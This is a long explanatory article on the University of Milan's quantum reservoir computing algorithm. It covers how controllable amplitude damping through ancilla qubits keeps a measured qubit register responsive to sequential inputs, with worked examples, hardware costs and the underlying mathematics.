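# The University of Milan's quantum reservoir computer and its use of noise and damping

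## The announcement and the ideas behind it

On 4 May 2026 the University of Milan announced an artificial-intelligence algorithm for quantum computers that processes data arriving in sequence, such as market prices or weather readings. According to the university's press release, *Computer quantistici* (2026), a team under the physicist Enrico Prati developed it, and the journal *npj Quantum Information* published the work. Emanuele Ricci, Francesco Monzani, Luca Nigro and Prati wrote the article, *Quantum reservoir computing induced by controllable damping* (2026). Their algorithm feeds a series of numbers into a small group of quantum bits one at a time. After each number, it reads the bits, then nudges each one partway back to 0. It turns the readings into a prediction using a weighted sum fitted to earlier data.

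In its press release, the university describes the algorithm as exploiting background noise, meaning any uncontrolled interaction between the quantum bits and their surroundings, and compares this to the way neurons work amid disturbance. The release covers two successive papers by the same group, and only the earlier one relies on the machine's own noise. In the published algorithm, the team adds the useful disturbance on purpose and can adjust its strength. The university also mentions this mechanism, which it describes as producing the disturbance on command.

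### The project's history

The researchers say they noticed in 2015 that a special family of AI algorithms might benefit from the noise that spoils most quantum computations, but they had no hardware to demonstrate it. Prati's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists talks on related subjects in Hokkaido in July 2014, on electronics for quantum neuromorphic devices (hardware that imitates networks of nerve cells), and in Sendai in February 2017, on brain emulation "at the edge between noise and quantum information processing". The titles make the 2015 date plausible but don't prove it. According to Molteni, Destri and Prati's *Optimization of the Memory Reset Rate of a Quantum Echo-State Network* (2022), two other researchers, Keisuke Fujii and Kohei Nakajima, published the first proposal to use qubits in this way in 2017.

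The university's account omits the step described in that 2022 paper. A year before the project's main funding began, Riccardo Molteni, Claudio Destri and Prati had already run a network of this family on one of IBM's quantum computers. Their network made no use of noise and forgot old data because, at every step, there was a fixed probability that its qubits would all be reset to 0.

The funding came at the end of 2023 from the PNRR, Italy's plan for spending its share of the European Union's pandemic recovery money. One of the grants supports PhysiComp, short for "Noise as a resource in low power physical computing". According to Politecnico di Milano's *PhysiComp*, the project aims to process time series with very little energy by using noise to help with the computation, both on chips with artificial spiking neurons and on quantum computers.

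On 12 September 2024 Monzani, Ricci and colleagues posted the first result as a preprint, *Non-unital noise in a superconducting quantum computer as a computational resource*. They argued that one kind of noise, the loss of energy from the qubits, keeps such a network working. They called the results of their own hardware runs relatively poor and attributed this to the machines' low error rates, which had fallen below the level the network needs. They therefore needed new algorithms to supply the missing damping.

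The same four researchers then presented a version of quantum reservoir computing that does not depend on how noisy the machine is, because it imitates energy loss with ordinary quantum computer operations (Ricci, Monzani and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Quantum reservoir computing induced by controllable damping*, is the August 2025 preprint of the article announced in 2026. The university lists possible uses for the algorithm, including gene sequences, financial series, the load on electricity grids and a "digital twin" of the Earth for weather forecasting, but the researchers tested it only on two artificial series that are standard benchmarks in the field.

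### Reservoir computing in a small example

Most neural networks learn by adjusting all their internal connections, but reservoir computing trains only a simple formula, called the readout. A fixed system, the reservoir, reacts to a series of inputs. A computer records the reactions, and the readout turns these recordings into the desired output. The two original forms of reservoir computing, the echo state network and the liquid state machine, date from the early 2000s. The Milan algorithm is a quantum version of the echo state network, a recurrent network whose present state carries a fading trace, or echo, of past inputs.

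A reservoir with two nodes, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the procedure. The input $u_t$ is a series of coin flips, written as +1 and −1, and the nodes follow fixed rules:

$$a_t = u_t + 0.5\,b_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = 0.5\,a_{t-1}$$

Node $a$ takes in the new flip and half of what $b$ held a moment ago, while $b$ takes half of what $a$ held. Suppose the task is to report the previous flip. Neither node stores it cleanly, so the readout must find weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ for which $w_a a_t + w_b b_t$ comes as close to it as possible. On a long series of flips, linear regression, the standard method for fitting a weighted sum to data, gives $a$ a weight of 0 and $b$ a weight of 1.875. Starting from two empty nodes, the first five steps look like this:

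| Step | Input | $a$ | $b$ | Readout, $1.875\,b$ | Target: previous input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.94 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.94 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.75 | −0.375 | −0.70 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.8125 | 0.375 | 0.70 | +1 |

The readout has the correct sign every time, and over a long series it accounts for about 94% of the variation in the target. Traces of older flips still circulating between the nodes cause the remaining error.

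With more nodes the arithmetic is the same. The computer stores the recordings in a matrix $H$, with one row for each time step and one column for each signal, and the target values in a column $\hat{y}$. The best weights in the least-squares sense are

$$w = (H^T H)^{-1} H^T \hat{y}$$

which a laptop computes in one go. Researchers discard the first stretch of the recording, the washout, because it still depends on how the reservoir started. They fit the weights on the next stretch and judge them on the remainder, which the regression has not seen. In simulations with 200 inputs, for instance, Ricci and colleagues threw away the first 20 steps and trained on 130. One recording can serve several tasks, since a new target changes only $\hat{y}$ and the reservoir need not run again.

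The two nodes above only add and scale, so a weighted sum of them could never reproduce the product of the last two inputs. A useful reservoir must also be nonlinear, so that its signals include products and powers of the inputs. Quantum systems are attractive candidates because the number of variables needed to describe them grows so fast as qubits are added. Molteni and colleagues count $4^N - 1$ internal variables for $N$ qubits, which comes to 16,383 for the seven-qubit circuits that the Milan group uses most. The inputs mix across this whole set of variables, but the readout uses only a small part of it, because Molteni and colleagues measured just one quantity per qubit. They called the remaining variables hidden nodes.

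### Why train only the readout

The more common way to do machine learning on a quantum computer is with a variational circuit, whose operations have adjustable settings. An ordinary computer tunes these settings by running the quantum circuit many times to estimate the error, changing the settings and repeating. Every round uses machine time. A more fundamental problem, called the barren plateau, is that as circuits grow, the error often becomes almost flat as a function of the settings. A small change in any setting then changes the error too little to measure, so the ordinary computer cannot determine how to adjust them.

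A quantum reservoir avoids both difficulties. The circuit has no settings to train. All the learning happens afterwards, in a regression that runs on an ordinary computer and has a single best solution. Ricci and colleagues give this as the main reason for choosing the method.

The drawback is that the reservoir isn't fitted to the task, so its fixed behaviour has to be suitable from the start. A few overall settings still matter a great deal, above all the strength of the damping, and the researchers find these by trying values in simulation. Ricci and colleagues concede that the best damping depends on both the task and the circuit, and that there is no general method for working it out in advance.

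### Qubits, shots and the Bloch sphere

A qubit, the unit of a quantum computer, gives 0 or 1 when someone measures it. Before that it can be in a combination of both, which physicists write as

$$\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$$

where $|\alpha|^2$ is the probability of reading 0 and $|\beta|^2$ the probability of reading 1. Operations called gates change $\alpha$ and $\beta$, or link several qubits so that their results become correlated. Measurement ends the combination: after a reading of 0 the qubit simply is in state 0.

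A single reading therefore says little. To learn the probabilities, researchers run the whole circuit many times and count. One run is a shot. If $n_0$ of $S$ shots gave 0 and $n_1$ gave 1, the signal that goes into the matrix $H$ is the average

$$\langle Z \rangle = \frac{n_0 - n_1}{S}$$

which lies between +1 (always 0) and −1 (always 1). Seventy zeros in a hundred shots make 0.4. The estimate carries a random error of at most about $1/\sqrt{S}$. Monzani and colleagues used 100,000 shots in simulation, for an error of roughly 0.003, and 13,500 on IBM's hardware, for roughly 0.009. A faint trace of an old input can vanish below that level even if the quantum state still holds it.

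The Milan circuits measure the qubits in the middle of the computation. In every shot, the circuit encodes the first input in the qubits and measures them. The qubits continue from the state in which the measurement left them, and the circuit repeats these steps for each later input. Each input changes the probabilities of the next reading, and each reading determines the state from which the qubits continue, so the statistics over many shots retain a memory of earlier inputs.

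The Bloch sphere represents the state of a single qubit as a point on or inside a sphere. State 0 is at the north pole and state 1 is at the south pole. Every other combination $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$ has its own point on the surface, and the height of the point is the average $\langle Z \rangle$. Gates on one qubit rotate the sphere. Points in the interior represent uncertain states, or mixtures, such as a qubit that is in state 0 in some shots and in state 1 in others. The maximally mixed state is at the centre, and measuring it in any direction gives either outcome with equal probability.

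A qubit at the centre of the sphere gives 0 and 1 half the time each, as does a qubit on the equator, which is in an equal combination of the two. A suitable gate can rotate the qubit on the equator to a pole and make the next reading certain. No gate can do this for a qubit at the centre, because rotating a sphere leaves its centre where it is. A reservoir whose inputs arrive as rotations therefore stops responding to them once its qubits are maximally mixed. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.9 both have no effect, so the readout contains no information about which one was applied. A system of $N$ qubits can't be pictured as a sphere, but it also has a maximally mixed state, in which all $2^N$ outcomes are equally likely and which no gate can change.

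Repeated measurement is needed to extract the signal, but it also pushes the qubits towards this state and so gradually erases the signal. Averaged over the shots, a measurement moves the qubit's point horizontally onto the axis between the poles, which brings it closer to the centre unless it was already on the axis. If a qubit starts at the north pole and each input rotates it by 60 degrees, its average height is 0.5 after the first measurement, 0.25 after the second, and less than 0.001 after the tenth.

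### Three kinds of noise

Physicists describe any change to a quantum state, whether from a gate, a measurement or noise, as a quantum channel, which maps the state before the change to the state after it. A channel is unital if it leaves the maximally mixed state unchanged, and non-unital otherwise. For a single qubit, the maximally mixed state is the centre of the Bloch sphere.

Monzani and colleagues compare three textbook models of noise, each with an intensity $\gamma$:

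| Noise | What happens to the qubit | Effect on the Bloch sphere | Unital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude damping | It loses energy to its surroundings, so a qubit in state 1 sometimes drops to state 0 | The sphere shrinks and moves up towards the north pole | No |
| Phase damping | It keeps its energy, but the relation between its 0 part and its 1 part blurs | The sphere narrows towards the axis between the poles | Yes |
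| Depolarising noise | It sometimes loses its state altogether and becomes random | The sphere shrinks evenly towards the centre | Yes |

Amplitude damping is asymmetric because energy flows one way, so a qubit in 1 can fall to 0 but a qubit in 0 stays there. With a 10% chance of a fall from 1 to 0, it changes the maximally mixed state's even odds to 55% for 0 and 45% for 1. This moves the qubit's point from the centre of the Bloch sphere to a height of 0.1, where a rotation can change the state again. Phase damping and depolarising noise can't move the point from the centre, and neither can measurement, which on average acts like phase damping at full strength.

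Real machines have all of these kinds of noise at once. Monzani and colleagues examined the noise model of an IBM computer and found that the mixture was non-unital overall, which is why native noise could help their network. The unital part also did harm, and users have no simple way to remove it while keeping the rest. If they deliberately imitate amplitude damping, they can at least choose the strength of the useful part.

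### Why a sequence processor must forget

A system has fading memory when older inputs influence its present output less and less. The formal definition that Monzani and colleagues use compares two input series $u$ and $v$ by a distance that discounts the past,

$$d_\omega(u,v) = \sup_{t \le 0} \; \omega_t \, |u_t - v_t|$$

where $t = 0$ is the present and the weight $\omega_t$ falls from 1 towards zero as $t$ goes further back. The supremum picks out the largest discounted difference. Two series that differ only in the remote past are close together by this measure, however large the difference was at the time. Fading memory means that the output is a continuous function with respect to this distance, so that series close together in this sense give outputs close together.

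The two-node example shows why a reservoir must forget old inputs. The factor 0.5 in its rules makes old flips die out. If the factor were 1, they would never fade. After 100 steps node $b$ would hold the sum of fifty past flips, and the previous flip would account for 2% of its variation, too little for the readout to recover it. The typical size of the signals would also keep growing, so weights fitted early in the series would be wrong later. If the factor were 0, the reservoir would remember nothing. With 0.5, the readout recovers the previous flip to about 94% but the one before that to only about 6%, so a task that depends on older inputs needs a reservoir with more nodes or slower forgetting.

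Molteni and colleagues found the same trade-off with qubits. Without resets, too much of the circuits' initial state could survive and weaken the effect of the inputs, while resetting at every step erased all the inputs. The circuits scored highest at recovering past inputs when the chance of a reset was near one half.

Noise can replace the resets because each disturbance partly erases what the qubits held before. In simulations by Monzani and colleagues, all three kinds of noise removed the correlation between earlier and later readings at comparable rates, but only amplitude damping improved the network's memory. The Bloch sphere suggests a reason, since the next rotation can still move a qubit at the north pole but not one at the centre, even though both have lost every past input.

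## How the algorithm works, step by step

The Milan circuit consists of one block of operations, which it repeats for every number in the input series. In the preprint by Ricci and colleagues, the register usually has seven qubits, and each block does five things to it:

1. It rotates every qubit by an angle that depends on the new input.
2. It links neighbouring qubits with entangling gates, which make their readings correlated.
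3. It measures all the qubits, without resetting them.
4. It couples each qubit to an ancilla, a helper qubit that starts in state 0, and through it pushes any qubit that read 1 partway back to 0.
5. It resets the ancilla to 0.

Monzani and colleagues had already used the first three operations in 2024, though they rotated about two axes instead of one. The last two operations make up the induced damping.

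### Encoding and measuring an input

The rotations are RX gates, which turn the Bloch sphere about a horizontal axis. If an RX gate turns a qubit by an angle $x$ from one of the poles, the next measurement gives the opposite value with probability $\sin^2(x/2)$. A turn of 60 degrees, for example, changes the value in a quarter of the shots.

All the qubits are rotated by the same angle, which in the preprint's formula is the input in radians. *Quantum reservoir computing with repeated measurements on superconducting devices* (Yasuda, Suzuki and colleagues, 2023) describes a related reservoir, run on IBM machines, that first multiplied each input by a constant, which was 2 in the benchmark tests. Ricci and colleagues mention no such factor. The inputs in one of their two benchmarks never exceed 0.1, so unless their code rescales them, a rotation changes a qubit from 0 to 1 in at most 0.25%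 of shots.

The simpler of the team's two circuits entangles the qubits with CNOT gates. A CNOT has a control qubit and a target qubit, and it flips the target if the control is in state 1. The circuit rotates the first qubit and applies a CNOT from it to the second, then rotates the second and applies a CNOT from it to the third, and so on:

$$U(x) = \prod_i \mathrm{CX}^{\,i,\,i+1} \, R_X^{\,i}(x)$$

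The other circuit uses Toffoli gates, which have two control qubits and flip a third, the target, only if both controls are in state 1. Each gate therefore couples three qubits.

Two qubits are enough to show what a CNOT adds. Suppose both start in 0 and the input rotates each by 60 degrees. The first qubit ends in 1 with probability 0.25. The CNOT passes the first qubit's value, 0 or 1, to the second qubit, whose own rotation then flips it with probability 0.25.

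| First reading | Second reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 |

The two readings agree in 75% of shots, whereas they would agree in 62.5% without the CNOT. The extra agreement depends on the input, so the readout can use it as a further signal.

### The damping gate in numbers

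The damping comes after the measurement so that it can prepare the qubits for the next input without changing the current reading. If it came before, some of the qubits that the input had turned to 1 would fall back to 0 before the computer read them. At the stronger of the two settings below, this would shrink the difference between the averages for any two inputs by about 15%.

It takes two gates. A CNOT copies the qubit's value to the ancilla. The ancilla then controls an RX rotation of the qubit by a fixed angle $\vartheta$, so the qubit turns only if the ancilla is in state 1. With the qubit written first and the ancilla second, the two possible cases are

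$$|0,0\rangle \;\to\; |0,0\rangle \;\to\; |0,0\rangle$$

$$|1,0\rangle \;\to\; |1,1\rangle \;\to\; \cos\tfrac{\vartheta}{2}\,|1,1\rangle \;-\; i\sin\tfrac{\vartheta}{2}\,|0,1\rangle$$

A qubit that read 0 stays at 0. One that read 1 moves to 0 with probability

$$p = \sin^2(\vartheta/2)$$

The probability that damping turns a 1 into a 0 is 0.087 for $\vartheta = 0.6$ and 0.152 for $\vartheta = 0.8$. These are the two angles the team used on IBM's hardware, and 0.8 was also the best value in its simulations. At $\vartheta = 0.8$, damping changes an even split of 1,000 shots into about 576 zeros and 424 ones, and moves the qubit from the centre of the Bloch sphere to 0.15 above it.

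The preprint describes the same gate in a one-line formula that can't be right as printed:

$$\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle \;\to\; \left(\alpha + i\sin\tfrac{\vartheta}{2}\right)|0\rangle + \beta\cos\tfrac{\vartheta}{2}\,|1\rangle$$

For a qubit already in state 0, where $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the probabilities would add up to 1.15 at $\vartheta = 0.8$. The sine term needs a factor $\beta$, since only the part of the state in 1 should move. The appendix includes the ancilla and correctly derives the sine squared, but its last sentence has a cosine instead of the sine, which would send 85% of the ones to 0. These look like writing errors, because the gate sequence is clear and gives the probabilities above.

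The appendix also drops a term that does affect the computation. After the controlled rotation, a qubit that read 1 is in a superposition of 0 and 1, and no measurement follows until the next input has arrived. The next rotation therefore adds to the damping rotation, and the qubit changes value with probability

$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{x+\vartheta}{2}\right)$$

With $\vartheta = 0.8$, an input of +0.1 gives 18.9% and an input of −0.1 gives 11.8%. If the damping left a plain mixture of zeros and ones, both inputs would give 15.3%, and the sign of the input would be lost. The leftover superposition therefore seems to help, although it means the gate differs from textbook amplitude damping.

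*Controllable Quantum Memory Capacity in Quantum Reservoir Networks with Tunable partial-SWAPs* (Connerty and Evans, 2026) uses the same two gates, followed by another CNOT from the qubit to the ancilla. The ancilla then ends in 1 only if the qubit has dropped to 0. Resetting the ancilla completes an exact amplitude damping step. The damping probability is again a squared sine, $\sin^2(\pi\gamma/2)$, where $\gamma$ is the paper's setting for the strength of the exchange.

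A single qubit that turns by the same angle at every step illustrates the effect of the Milan gate over many steps. Without damping, its average reading fades towards zero whether the angle is 60 degrees or 30. With $\vartheta = 0.8$, the average settles near 0.44 for 60 degrees and near 0.70 for 30 degrees, so the two inputs remain distinguishable however long the series runs.

### Why the reset is indispensable

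After the damping, the ancilla still holds a copy of the reading, which would disrupt the next damping if it were kept. If a qubit reads 1 twice in a row, the first CNOT sets the ancilla to 1 and the second flips it back to 0, so no rotation follows and the qubit is not damped. If the qubit reads 1 and then 0, the ancilla stays at 1, and the rotation pushes the qubit away from 0. Over many steps, these errors would cancel the bias towards 0 that the damping is meant to create.

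The same conclusion follows from a more general argument, because gates and averaged measurements are unital for the qubits and ancillas taken together, just as they are for the qubits alone. If the whole set reaches its maximally mixed state, only a reset can bring it out, because a reset puts an ancilla in state 0 whatever state it was in. Franceschetto, Mujal and Martínez-Peña (2026), in *Measurement-enabled online quantum processing with amplitude encoding*, show that measuring a qubit and then resetting it is equivalent, on average, to discarding the qubit and bringing in a fresh one.

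*Overcoming the Coherence Time Barrier in Quantum Machine Learning on Temporal Data* (Hu, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes another design with the same need. The design divides the register into memory qubits, which the computer never measures, and readout qubits, which it measures and resets at every step. The reservoir's output can be written as a Volterra series, a sum of terms that each depend on a product of past inputs. Without the reset, all these terms become trivial, and the output no longer depends on the inputs.

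A reset alone is not enough. The ideal circuit of Yasuda and colleagues couples each qubit to an ancilla with a CNOT, then measures and resets the ancilla, but has no rotation from the ancilla back to the qubit. A qubit at the centre of the Bloch sphere therefore stays there. The ancilla copies its value, the reset erases the copy, and the qubit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Yasuda and colleagues acknowledge that the output of a perfect version of their circuit would eventually stop depending on the inputs. The circuit worked on IBM's machines, and they think the hardware's own non-unital noise is the likely reason. The controlled rotation in the Milan circuit produces a non-unital effect deliberately.

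The algorithm never resets the seven reservoir qubits, which process the data and carry the memory from step to step. Ricci and colleagues present this as an advantage. The algorithm still needs a supply of ancilla qubits in the zero state, which it gets by resetting used ancillas or using new ones.

### From readings to a prediction

Each shot gives seven bits per time step, one for each qubit, with 0 counted as +1 and 1 as −1. The simplest signals are the seven single-qubit averages $\langle Z_i \rangle$. The team also averages products of these values, which adds signals without further measurements because the bits are already stored. The product for a pair of qubits is +1 when their readings agree and −1 when they differ. The product for a triple is +1 when an even number of the three qubits read 1. Seven qubits form 21 pairs and 35 triples, so the readout has 7 signals with single qubits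 only, 28 with pairs added and 63 with triples added as well.

The preprint shows what pair averages reveal by comparing two states of two qubits. In $|{+}{+}\rangle$, each qubit is separately in an equal combination of 0 and 1, so the readings 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally likely. In the entangled state $|\phi^+\rangle$, the readings are always 00 or 11, with equal probability. Each qubit alone averages zero in both states. The pair average $\langle Z_1 Z_2 \rangle$ is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. (The preprint prints the label $|\phi^+\rangle$ for both values, which makes the example look contradictory.)

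Ricci and colleagues say that these joint averages let the readout exploit the quantum part of the system, which they see as a potential quantum advantage. The example doesn't demonstrate such an advantage, because a pair average of 1 means only that the readings always agree, which would also be true of two ordinary coins glued together. The average can distinguish these two states, but it can't show that a state is entangled.

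In the CNOT version, an ordinary computer can use random numbers to produce all the correlations. Every shot begins a step with a known string of bits. The rotations then flip each qubit with a known probability, $\sin^2(x/2)$ if it last read 0 and $\sin^2((x+\vartheta)/2)$ if it last read 1. Each CNOT flips the next qubit if the one before it has ended in 1. Once the two angles are added, there is only one path to each string of readings, so no paths can interfere. Seven random numbers per step reproduce a shot exactly, and each extra qubit requires only one more. This follows from the gate order in the preprint's formula and holds for a machine without noise. It doesn't hold for the Toffoli version, where a qubit can control another gate between its damping rotation and its next input rotation.

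Training uses the least-squares formula given earlier for the matrix $H$. With all 63 signals and 130 training steps, $H$ has 130 rows and 63 columns, so there are about two training steps per weight. The Milan group discards 20 steps for the washout. Other groups discard between 10 and 100, depending on how quickly their reservoirs' memory fades and how long their series are.

More signals don't always help. When Ricci and colleagues raised the number of signals to about 130, the same as the number of training steps, the network's ability to recover past inputs fell almost to zero. With as many weights as steps, the regression can overfit. It matches the training data exactly, including the random errors from a finite number of shots, and its weights then fail on new data. Performance recovered when the team added still more signals, but the main experiments use well under 130. Seven qubits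 give 127 different products, so using all of them would bring the readout very close to the worst point.

A common safeguard against overfitting is regularisation, which penalises large weights. The preprint's formula doesn't include it. Connerty and Evans use ridge regression, the standard form, which minimises

$$\|Hw - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

and so gives the weights

$$w = (H^T H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^T \hat{y}$$

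where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose 0.00001 for recovering past inputs and 0.0001 for a harder, nonlinear task. Even such a small penalty stops the regression from balancing huge positive weights against huge negative ones. It would have been an easy addition to the Milan readout, which instead relies on having few signals and many shots.

### What the damping costs

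In simulation, one ancilla is enough for the whole register, because the program can reset it and move on to the next qubit. Using only one also keeps the matrices small. For a real machine, Ricci and colleagues suggest spreading the work over the many spare qubits on the processor. The IBM processor they used has 133 qubits. Using fresh ancillas reduces the number of resets, which take time and introduce errors.

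The chip's wiring limits this. On IBM's processors, a two-qubit gate acts directly only on neighbouring qubits, and moving a state across the chip takes extra SWAP gates, each of which adds its own errors. Franceschetto and colleagues ran into this limit with a reservoir that also needs ancillas. They wanted to monitor five memory qubits on a 156-qubit machine, but in their layout only three of the five had a neighbour free to act as an ancilla.

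The damping also adds a CNOT and a controlled rotation for every qubit at every step. The controlled rotation is usually built from two more CNOTs, while the encoding needs only about one CNOT per qubit, so damping would account for roughly three quarters of the two-qubit gates in the CNOT version. These gates are among the more error-prone operations on present machines. Connerty and Evans add that as the register grows, the Milan design needs a deeper circuit, meaning more operations that must run in sequence, and that their own doesn't. They don't say which part of the Milan circuit causes this, but the chain of CNOTs would, since its gates must run one after another, and so would a single shared ancilla.

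Each run must then be repeated thousands of times. Ricci and colleagues took 50,000 shots in simulation and 10,800 on hardware, although the 120 batches of 60 shots they list make only 7,200. At 10,800 shots, a series of 80 inputs and seven qubits requires about 6 million measurements and, if every ancilla is reused at each step, as many resets. That is modest for the field, where Yasuda and colleagues made about 98 million measurements and as many resets in one 1,000-step experiment. Compiling and running the circuit took about 63 seconds, and preparing the results for the regression on an ordinary computer took another five minutes. They concluded that their system was still too slow for real-time use.

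Measuring during the run saves time. Without it, the computer must rerun the circuit from the start for each reading, so 100 inputs take 5,050 steps per shot instead of 100. Yasuda and colleagues measured 226 seconds for one output series when they restarted the circuit each time and 8.1 seconds when they read ancillas along the way. When measuring during the run, the run time is proportional to the number of inputs multiplied by the number of shots, as Hu and colleagues also note for their design.

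The memory that holds measurement results on IBM's system also limits the length of a single run. It restricted Franceschetto and colleagues to about 400 steps per circuit, so they cut longer series into windows of 368 inputs. The windows overlapped by 50 inputs to give the reservoir time to forget each window's starting state. Connerty and Evans ran 1,000 steps in one circuit on a different IBM machine. They paused for 8 microseconds at every step to reduce the risk of overloading the memory, so one shot took at least 8 milliseconds and their 60,000 shots took at least eight minutes.

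It looks possible to do the damping with fewer qubits and operations. The computer has already measured each qubit when the ancilla copies its value, so the copy adds no information to the stored result. A machine that can choose its next gate based on a measurement result could apply the rotation directly to every qubit measured as 1. Without errors, this would have the same effect and wouldn't need an ancilla, a reset or any additional two-qubit gate, as long as the machine could act on the result before the qubit lost its state.

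## What the mathematics proves

Repeated measurement pushes the qubits towards the maximally mixed state, where they no longer respond to inputs, and damping pulls them away from it. Monzani and colleagues formalize this argument in a 2024 preprint, revised in 2025, and Ricci and colleagues reuse it for the induced version.

### The distance argument

The team uses the trace distance to measure how far apart two states are:

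$$D(\rho,\sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\rho-\sigma\|_1$$

The trace distance between two quantum states is $D = \frac{1}{2}\|\rho - \sigma\|_1$, where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are their density matrices, which can describe mixtures as well as pure states. The trace norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of $\rho - \sigma$. Someone who receives one of the two states, each equally likely, and makes the best possible measurement identifies it correctly with probability $(1+D)/2$, which rises from 1/2 (guessing) at $D = 0$ to certainty at $D = 1$. For a single qubit, $D$ is half the straight-line distance between the states' points in the Bloch sphere, so each pole is 0.5 from the centre.

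Suppose a reservoir in state $\rho$ receives either the input $x$ or the input $y$. Monzani and colleagues limit how different the two resulting states can be:

$$D(\rho_x,\rho_y) \;\le\; C(U)\cdot C(|x-y|)\cdot D(\rho, I/d)$$

The two constants depend on the encoding circuit and on the gap between the inputs. $I/d$ is the maximally mixed state, with $d = 2^N$ for $N$ qubits. For one qubit that someone has just measured, an RX rotation gives an exact result:

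$$D(\rho_x,\rho_y) = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{|x-y|}{2}\right) D(\rho, I/2)$$

Inputs of 0.3 and 0.5 produce states 0.10 apart if the qubit starts at a pole, 0.05 apart if it starts halfway to the centre, and identical states if it starts at the centre.

In general, the inequality sets only an upper limit on how well a reservoir can distinguish its inputs. A reservoir close to the maximally mixed state must distinguish them poorly, but being far from that state doesn't guarantee that it will do better. For example, a qubit at the end of the horizontal axis of rotation is as far from the maximally mixed state as possible and still doesn't respond to the input. The team's evidence that greater distance helps in practice comes from a simulation averaged over 100 random inputs.

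Two further relations describe what happens to the distance during a step:

$$\|U\rho U^\dagger - I/d\|_1 = \|\rho - I/d\|_1$$

$$\Big\|\sum_m \Pi_m\,\rho\,\Pi_m - I/d\Big\|_1 \le \|\rho - I/d\|_1$$

$U$ is the encoding circuit and $\Pi_m$ picks out the measurement outcome $m$. Both preprints write the second relation with a single $\Pi$ instead of the sum, which would describe one outcome in one shot. The relation fails for a single shot, because a complete measurement leaves the qubits in a definite string of bits, which is as far from the maximally mixed state as any state can be. The loss appears only in the average over shots, which the readout uses.

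These relations show that the distance never grows, but not that it falls to zero. Morguí-Sancho, Manzano and colleagues (2026) prove in *General theory of monitored Quantum Reservoir Computing* that it does fall to zero for one qubit, because repeated rotation and measurement take any starting state to the maximally mixed state. The exceptions are rotations that map the vertical axis onto itself, such as a half turn, which only swaps the poles.

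The same holds for the Milan circuit with CNOT gates and no damping, for any number of qubits. If the inputs stay clear of 0 and a half turn, each block can take any string of bits to any other and leaves the uniform distribution unchanged. Repeating such blocks therefore drives every starting distribution towards the uniform one.

### One damped qubit

A single qubit is enough to show how damping changes the outcome. Let $m$ be its average reading $\langle Z\rangle$ after a measurement, which is also its height in the Bloch sphere. Ideal damping turns a 1 into a 0 with probability $g$ and raises the average to $g + (1-g)m$. The next input rotates the qubit by an angle $x$, and the measurement keeps only the vertical part of its position. The new average is

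$$m' = \cos(x)\,\big[\,g + (1-g)\,m\,\big]$$

Without damping, $g = 0$ and every step multiplies the average by $\cos(x)$. The best damping angle in the Milan simulations, $\vartheta = 0.8$, corresponds to $g = 0.152$. The table is for a qubit that starts in state 0 and receives the same input at every step.

| Step | $x=0.5$, no damping | $x=0.3$, no damping | $x=0.5$, $g=0.152$ | $x=0.3$, $g=0.152$ |
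|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

After ten steps the undamped qubit still separates the two inputs better than the damped one, by 0.36 against 0.25. By step 100 its two averages differ by only 0.01, about the random error of the 10,800 shots that Ricci and colleagues took on hardware. The damped averages stay 0.24 apart for as long as the series runs. They settle at

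$$m^* = \frac{g\cos x}{1-(1-g)\cos x}$$

which is different for every angle between 0 and a half turn.

When the inputs vary, applying the rule repeatedly gives the average as a sum over the past:

$$m_t = g\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (1-g)^j \,\cos(x_t)\cos(x_{t-1})\cdots\cos(x_{t-j})$$

This formula has both properties a reservoir needs. The products of cosines combine inputs from different times nonlinearly, and the factors $(1-g)^j$ make old inputs fade. At $g = 0.152$, the terms that involve the input from ten steps ago make up at most 19% of the total weight, and those that involve the input from twenty steps ago make up at most 4%. Only the present input remains when damping is full ($g=1$), and the whole sum is zero when there is no damping ($g=0$) because of the factor $g$ in front.

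With the superposition that the Milan gate leaves behind, the averages settle near 0.71 for $x = 0.5$ and 0.85 for $x = 0.3$. These values are closer together than in the ideal case but still distinct.

How quickly an undamped qubit loses its signal depends on the size of the inputs. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the signal typically shrinks by about 17% per step and is below 0.001 after 40 steps. For the benchmark series, whose inputs are at most 0.1, one undamped qubit would keep about 90% of its signal after 200 steps, unless the team's code rescales the inputs. The argument proves that the signal eventually disappears, but not that it does so within a particular run.

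Depolarising noise only speeds up the loss. If it replaces the qubit's state with the maximally mixed one with probability $s$ at each step, the undamped rule becomes

$$m' = (1-s)\cos(x)\,m$$

With $s = 0.152$ and $x = 0.3$, the average after ten steps is 0.12 instead of 0.63. Phase damping just before the measurement changes nothing in this model, because the measurement already has the same effect at full strength.

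Damping still works when some depolarising noise is present. With $g = 0.152$ and a 5% chance of depolarising at each step, the averages for the two inputs settle near 0.43 and 0.60 instead of 0.52 and 0.76, so the gap between them narrows from 0.24 to 0.17.

### Why a unital reservoir gives a constant output

The general result behind these examples comes from Martínez-Peña and Ortega (2022), in *Quantum reservoir computing in finite dimensions*. It concerns strictly contractive channels, which bring every pair of states closer together by at least a fixed proportion:

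$$\|\Phi(\rho)-\Phi(\sigma)\|_1 \le r\,\|\rho-\sigma\|_1, \qquad r<1$$

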